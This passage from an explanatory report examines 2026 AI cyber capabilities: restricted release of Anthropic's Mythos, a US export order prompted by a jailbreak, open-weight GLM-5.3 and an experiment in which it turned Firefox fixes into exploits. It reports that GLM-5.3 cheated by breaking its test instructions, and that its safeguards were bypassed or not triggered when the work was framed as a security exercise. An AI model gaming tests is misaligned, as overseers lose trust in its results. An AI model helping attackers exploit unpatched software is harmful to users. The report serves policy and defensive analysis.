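Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and each real bug takes time to understand, fix and test. To help, Anthropic had outside firms check many findings before reporting them, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and set up a $35 million fund in August. But the fund pays in credits for using Claude, and exhausted volunteers are short of time rather than computation. The credits will help to the extent that AI can take over the checking and patching, which is one of the things Anthropic wants the grants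 to test.

Small security teams outside Glasswing benefited only indirectly. A hospital's three-person IT department is safer when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product it uses, provided it installs the update. But nobody with Mythos Preview was examining the booking system that a local contractor built for the hospital years ago. A small credit union outside the project also had to use weaker tools for daily work such as catching fraud, whereas one bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody broke into a customer's email account.

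Most of these teams could not apply for a Mythos-class model until 6 October, six months after the launch partners got one. By Epoch AI's seven-month figure, that left them a head start of about one month. In the meantime, they could use public models, which could already find plenty of flaws.

Withholding the model still looks better than releasing it to everyone in April. A general release would have given attackers a model that was good at writing exploits, while maintainers would have had the same flaws to fix with less warning. Glasswing protected people who use software from large companies. It did much less for people who depend on code that nobody is paid to repair, and a longer head start would help them only if somebody used it to fix that code.

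### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the Fable or Mythos models. This applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

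The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found all of them, and every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

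If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because the government had not made the order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted. The jailbreak may also not have been its only reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Mythos going to partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

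The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The exemption covered the organisations named in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, and a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, said many were Fortune 500 companies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

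In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

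The legal basis was new. Export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border or pass to a foreigner. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the law didn't yet cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

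The episode shows how insecure rented access is. A business in Lyon or Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. Some European politicians called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI. American customers suffered too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies, just as more of them were hoping to use the models for defence. The suspension would not have affected an attacker running an open-weight model on his own machine.

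The government's caution had some merit. On 12 June nobody outside Anthropic and Amazon could easily tell how far the jailbreak went, and switching off a closed model can be reversed, unlike publishing weights. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a transparent legal process and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases.

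An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The Commerce Department's action ten days later was compulsory. Kate Koren, a CSIS analyst and former Commerce Department official, called the partial release of 26 June a practical interim step, but warned in the Reuters story that the longer American companies lacked a settled way to release new models widely, the more ground China would gain.

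### The NSA and research on encryption

By the end of the year, the government's attention had shifted from the models to what their developers were discovering with them. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The Financial Times traced the alarm to unpublished results from both companies.

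Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause in it. They said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

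Findings are harder to control than a model. Anthropic can switch off Mythos for a customer who misuses it, but a mathematical attack on a cipher can be shared in a document, and whoever has the document may not need AI to use it. Secrecy also fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Finding the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, so the main obstacle to repeating that kind of work is getting a good enough model. Even a modest delay before others learn of an attack can still help, because replacing a widely used cipher takes years.

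Secrecy also has a downside for defenders. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, after sharing advance copies with the US government and companies. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication. If a small team working with the NSA had found the attack and kept it secret, other cryptographers might have kept recommending HAWK.

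## Open release by a large follower: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it couldn't stop another company from building a similar model and giving it away. The Chinese company Z.ai did so on 28 August 2026, when it published the weights of GLM-5.3, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

By several measures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the main skill that Project Glasswing had kept from the public. Small security teams could not apply for a Mythos-class model until 6 October. Attackers with enough hardware could download a rough equivalent 39 days earlier, as could the teams.

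### Two releases in ten weeks

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, under a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

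Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities and wanted time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. A few security partners got access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

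Two weeks probably could not have made much difference to misuse. Z.ai had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these run on Z.ai's servers and are not included in the download. The downloaded model still tends to refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but people with the weights can remove that tendency. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

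GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even when unmodified. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple methods got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on an exploit in ten test tasks.

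Z.ai also changed the licence. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before they can offer the model to customers. The clause affects companies such as Amazon and Google, but a criminal group can ignore it.

### How well GLM-5.3 writes exploits

ExploitBench, a public test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a fairly direct comparison. It uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model receives the vulnerable software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the model on 16 milestones, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker likes, and reports the share it reached.

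In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Z.ai reports a score of 54 percent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's testing method may produce slightly higher scores, since its result for GLM-5.2 was three points above CAISI's, but GLM-5.3 would still be close to Mythos Preview if its score were three points lower.

In Anthropic's direct comparison, reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). The difference is small enough to be chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

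This was a big step for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to write an exploit on its own. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

By August, however, Anthropic had a better model, Mythos 5. In Z.ai's own comparison, it scored 78 percent on ExploitBench. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in the first two hours and Mythos 5 finished 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 finished 25 more and Mythos 5 finished 66 more. This looks very much like the situation Heim and Pilz imagined, in which a follower reaches dangerous capability X when the leader already has Y.

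### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the most detailed measurements of the capability lag made before GLM-5.3 appeared. It describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded novice to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A budget this small might hide a leader's advantage, but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

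The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. The Last Ones, the main example, has 32 steps and about 20 machines across four subnetworks. AISI ran each model on it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and counted the steps completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

Together, the tests put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

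CAISI used a statistical method to combine results from several benchmarks, placing models and tasks on one scale of difficulty. Epoch AI does something similar for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many subjects, and for its cybersecurity index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses the cybersecurity index to place GLM-5.3. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index.

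| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in several fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
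| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | Varies | 4 months on average |

The lag's trend is less clear than its size. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

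Epoch AI's cyber figure seems to conflict with Anthropic's comparison. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On that index, GLM-5.3 is therefore still some way below Mythos Preview, although the two nearly tied in Anthropic's exploit test. Both results can be right, because the index combines many benchmarks and GLM-5.3 may be strong on some and weak on others.

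### Why a lag in months can mislead

AI capabilities can improve a lot in four months. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, it was about four months behind at hacking, and in those four months the number of Firefox exploits rose from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's general lag is similarly hard to interpret. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

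These measurements also leave out models that nobody outside a company has seen. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* reports Epoch AI's warning that the true lag may therefore be longer. For a possible attacker, however, the measurements overstate the lag. Someone who could never have got permission to use Mythos Preview gained nothing from its existence in April, and the public Fable 5 blocked most hacking requests. For that person, GLM-5.3 may well have been the best model available anywhere for writing exploits.

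How GLM compares with Mythos depends on the benchmark. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, a claim based on narrow tests of detection. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8, but trailed it by 24 points on ExploitBench. CyberGym itself measures something narrower than useful discovery. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the paper introducing CyberGym reports 759 crashes, of which people could confirm only nine as new vulnerabilities.

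General indexes also give different estimates of the lag between open models and the frontier. The forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a popular chart of this lag using Epoch AI's index instead of another company's, and the curve was noticeably different.

Public benchmarks may overstate a follower's ability, because its training data can contain the answers or its developer can train for that kind of question. CAISI therefore also used a private test, in which models translate programs from one programming language to another. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a well-known public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81. A model may also cheat during a test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its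 instructions to get results, which makes a high score weaker evidence of ability.

The gap tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on its simulated networks, though AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a skill or loses track of the plan. The gap on long attacks has probably narrowed since. Irregular had found that GLM-5.2 solved none of its long scenarios, but Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, in separate tests from those where it cheated. Neither result is much evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company, since AISI's networks had no defenders watching for an intruder.

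### How a follower catches up

Followers need much less compute than leaders to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one eighty-sixth as many, for its open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 147 for Grok 4. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it is five times too high, Moonshot used only about one-seventeenth as much compute.

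An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train. If H100s cost $3 an hour and run at 40 percent of their rated speed, that comes to about $9 million. The final training run is only part of what a developer spends, but a follower can save on experiments by learning from what others publish. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its design, and developers often describe their training methods too. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems, so each can study the work of at least six others.

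Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training rather than training a new base model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model practised in a larger and more varied set of training environments. AI agents built many of these because Z.ai's staff couldn't make enough. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

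Some of these environments rewarded the model for finding security flaws. It got better at finding them, as Z.ai intended, but its ability to exploit them grew even faster. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24 to 54 percent. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2.

Because GLM-5.2 was already public, another company or a fairly poor state could have downloaded it in June and tried the same thing. It would have needed many chips and good environments, but it could have skipped the most expensive stage of training.

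The tasks a developer chooses to train a model on also make a big difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 on a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, but it scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench in a joint test by CAISI and AISI. It did not reach the most serious milestone, running any code the attacker likes, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on about 20.

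Distillation is another explanation that American officials and companies give for the speed of Chinese developers. Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models. According to a White House memorandum of 23 April, quoted in Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, distilled copies don't equal the originals and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

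Lebovic tested that claim on ten attack scenarios built from vulnerabilities Lebovic's team had found, including a way to take over accounts at a major American bank. The details were not public, so no model could have learned the answers. GLM-5.1, Z.ai's model from April, did better than Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus often beat Opus 4.6 too. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were still ahead of GLM-5.1.

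Ten scenarios is a small sample, and beating the supposed teacher doesn't disprove distillation, because a developer can copy another model's answers first and then improve on them with its own training. But the result counts against the idea that distilled models are only imitations. Z.ai also couldn't simply buy access to Mythos Preview to distil it. It may have learned something from GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, but most of GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits more likely came from Z.ai's own training.

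Stealing a model's weights would be a quicker way to catch up, but theft is not needed to explain GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from a model it had already published. A thief also has to move a very large file. The full version of GLM-5.3 is about 1,500 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, long enough for an alert company to notice. Criminals also have much less reason to steal a model once one of similar ability is free to download.

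### Why small actors depend on another company's decision

Z.ai is small compared with the American leaders. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about 1 percent of what Anthropic recently spent on compute in one quarter. But no criminal group or small firm could do what Z.ai does. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by July.

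Small actors therefore got the capability because a large company had caught up with Anthropic and decided to publish the result, not because they had caught up themselves. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, the strongest open-weight exploit writer available in late August to anyone with suitable hardware would probably have been Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 54 percent for GLM-5.3.

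This supports the argument that scaling AI doesn't equalise access, since only developers with large resources built these models. But the argument is only partly reassuring, because concentrated ownership keeps a capability away from small actors only if every owner keeps it private, and the seven or more Chinese developers have good commercial reasons not to. Publishing GLM-5.2 won Z.ai many users among Western developers, and the company still earns money from subscriptions and from running the models for customers. Z.ai also presents openness as a public service. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It says its models have already found more than 2,400.

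Developers can stop publishing weights, however. Epoch AI's data lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their developers' services, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. If more followers do the same, the lag for open-weight models will grow even if the followers keep pace, though models already released would not be affected.

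### What open models cost to use

AISI compared costs using each developer's advertised prices. It did this for full runs of a simulated network attack and for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
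| Average task that both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much as its closed equivalent, and V4-Pro cost almost nothing. The comparison favors the open models because it leaves out tasks that only the closed model could solve reliably. V4-Pro also did not get as far through the network as Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper and older Anthropic model.

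GLM-5.3 is also cheap. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $50 for Mythos 5. Per-token prices can exaggerate the saving, but Artificial Analysis also found that GLM-5.3 costs less per task, at $0.68 compared with $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Someone who can pay $46 for one run can usually pay $85. The savings matter more to people who need many runs, such as a volunteer who wants to check a large open-source project every week.

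### The hardware for a private copy

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, though it uses only about 40 billion of them for each token. That makes it faster to run than its size suggests, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. People can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, which lowers quality somewhat. KIberblick lists a full-precision version at 1,508 gigabytes and smaller versions at 801, 467 and 217 gigabytes.

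An ordinary gaming computer can't hold any of these. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, can only just load the 467-gigabyte version and would have little room left for long tasks. CAISI used data-centre chips to test GLM-5.2, which is about the same size. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 467-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3. Renting them at $3 an hour each costs about $4,000 a week, so a small company or a moderately successful criminal group could afford to run a private copy.

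KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This is true of cost, but a person running a private copy also doesn't need a provider's permission. KIberblick recognises this difference and stresses its benefits for defenders. It describes an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. American models similarly declined to help Hugging Face during a break-in, so it investigated with GLM-5.2 instead.

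Small actors can also avoid buying or renting chips by paying a company that hosts an open-weight model for many customers. AISI did this for its tests. Customers give up some privacy because the host can see what they ask, but they can choose among hosts with different rules.

Smaller models will reduce the hardware needed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and would take up about 200 gigabytes if compressed in the same proportion as the 467-gigabyte version. Lebovic found that a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat Opus 4.6 in some of the ten attack scenarios, whereas the previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less. If that held for writing exploits,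 a good gaming computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the finding concerns general benchmarks, and small models may take longer to handle the long, varied work a real attack requires.

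## What a small attacker could do: the Firefox experiment

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the new code is usually public for days or weeks before users receive it. During this delay, called the patch gap, a skilled reader can compare the new code with the old, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which can build exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can, could use the patch gap to compromise Firefox for about $1,000.

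Attackers have known about the patch gap for decades, but using it took specialists and time. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. The security firm Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws in 2020, and attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them, which is long enough for many customers to install an update.

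Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox. The model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. The median gap for those fixes was 19 days. But the researchers showed the model which code change to study, and they tested only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Epoch AI used the whole browser and a model that anyone can download.

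### Six versions out of six

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attempt to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users, then gave it no further help. Mozilla labels such fixes as routine improvements, so the model first had to recognise which changes concerned security.

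The goal was a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to the attacker. The visitor wouldn't have to click on or download anything. The attacker could use the page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep a person logged in, and then impersonate that person on some websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each version was current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would typically still have had more than four days before the next version came out, and longer against people who were slow to update.

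The published fixes were not enough to attack the newest versions. GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the protections that keep web pages away from a user's files, and it found the same one by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, so GLM-5.3 may not continue to succeed every time.

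No company's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but Ament and colleagues think nothing else distinguished them from real attackers. A small actor who rents GLM-5.3 from a hosting company may therefore not need much of a cover story.

### What the $1,000 leaves out

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after somebody has done the research. Epoch AI spent far more than that in total:

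| What Epoch AI paid for | Cost of using the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Firefox version, with the set-up finished | About $1,000 | A working exploit each time |
| All the work on Firefox, including set-up and tests | More than $100,000 | Six working exploits |
| Work on Google's Chrome browser | About $100,000 | No comparable exploit |

The Firefox work cost more than $16,000 per exploit when spread over six versions, or more than $33,000 when the failure with Chrome is included. Neither figure includes the researchers' wages.

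A person acting alone with a few thousand dollars could afford the last step but not the research, and would have to wait for somebody to publish or sell a working set-up. But repeating the research might cost much less than $100,000. Epoch AI paid for experiments to build a realistic offline test environment, and it had to keep the model from seeing anything published after each release. A criminal attacking today's Firefox wouldn't need that restriction. The savings are unknown and would depend heavily on the criminal's engineering skill.

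Avoiding hosting companies wouldn't necessarily cost more. Renting eight H100s, enough to hold a compressed copy of GLM-5.3, costs about $1,150 for 48 hours at $3 an hour each. The attack might take longer on one machine, and the compressed model might be somewhat worse at it.

A criminal group with several hundred thousand dollars could treat the research as an investment. Once it had a working set-up, it could produce a new exploit every week for about $52,000 a year. The first year would cost a little over $150,000 if the success rate held up. The group could also afford a failure like the one with Chrome, but not many. It probably gains the most uplift from GLM-5.3, because it has money and criminal experience but may have no browser specialists.

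A large state's intelligence agency could easily afford any of these sums, and it already employs the specialists. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation it wants using traditional techniques. A cheap exploit mostly saves such a team time. A poor state without such a team is in much the same position as the criminal group.

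The failure with Chrome is weak evidence that Chrome is safer. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded, and they point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. The uncertainty is still a disadvantage for an attacker, because somebody who has spent $100,000 without result doesn't know whether another $100,000 will be enough.

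Attackers can also learn from fixes to software whose source code is secret. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the old and new compiled versions of part of Microsoft Windows, without the source code. It built eight exploits from 21 fixes, each of which gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Epoch AI hasn't tried this with an open-weight model, but expects the threat to grow as such models improve.

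### From an exploit to an attack

An attacker whose exploit works on a test machine still has more to do before it can cause harm. Xiao and colleagues list some of the remaining steps: finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection. Firefox has about 200 million users, but most people use another browser, so an attacker targeting one particular company might find that nobody there uses Firefox. The stolen files also have to contain something useful, and the attacker has to use a stolen login before the company notices and cancels it.

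All of this takes time and skill, and the exploit gets less useful every day as people update. According to Xiao and colleagues, scarce expertise used to hold attackers back most when they were writing the exploit. GLM-5.3 therefore removes a large obstacle for a group that is already good at the other steps, such as a gang that has run fraud campaigns for years, but a novice would still have most of the work to do.

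### Whether more compute favours attackers or defenders

Mozilla can use the same models as its attackers, and better ones too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because an invader can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good.

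Their model of software starts with a program that has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, both at random. As long as neither number exceeds N, the number of flaws that the attacker can expect to have and the defender to have missed is

S = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each the number falls back to nine, and at 100 each it is zero.

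A small attacker can't match a large company's spending, but may need only one flaw. Rearranging the formula gives the number of flaws the attacker has to find to expect one that still works:

| Flaws the defender has repaired, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one that still works |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 |

In this model, a defender who has repaired half of the 100 flaws has done 25 times as much work as an attacker needs to do to get in. Going from 90 repairs to 99 takes the defender a tenth more work and makes the attacker's job ten times as hard. In practice the last few flaws would be harder to find, but Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for this doesn't change the basic pattern. A defender with a lot of compute therefore gets most of its protection from what it spends near the end of the search.

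Nobody knows how close Firefox or Chrome is to that point. Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) reports that Mozilla released more than seven times as many security fixes between February and October as in the same period of 2025. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) counts 1,072 security bugs fixed in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. These numbers could mean that the flaws are running out, or that there were always far more than anyone thought. In Anthropic's search with coordinated agents, new flaws kept turning up at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that many open-source projects are far from running out of them.

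Programmers also keep adding new flaws, which the model doesn't include. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defenders decisively only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. Google now has AI check new code before it goes into Chrome, and in May this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

Saxe, writing in July, thinks defenders have the better position. He argues that they outnumber attackers, have far more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anybody else sees it. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without transforming what attackers do. His argument is convincing for Google, which has all of these advantages. But defenders also include hospitals with three IT staff, and Google's chips help them only with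 Google's products. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects on related grounds to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because the defender's advantage at high investment depends on companies making that investment.

It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely know about the flaws defenders find, so repairing them achieves little. Repairs achieve much more if AI tools tend to find the same flaws. GLM-5.3 found the same second flaw in Firefox in every attempt, so Mozilla could probably have found it with the same model for a modest sum. One repair made that flaw useless to every attacker relying on it. But Mozilla had been searching Firefox with the best American models since February and had apparently missed it, so different models evidently don't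 find all the same flaws.

### How defenders' fixes help attackers

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is worthless to the attacker once the defender has found it. This isn't true during the patch gap, before users have the update, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw without repeating the defender's search.

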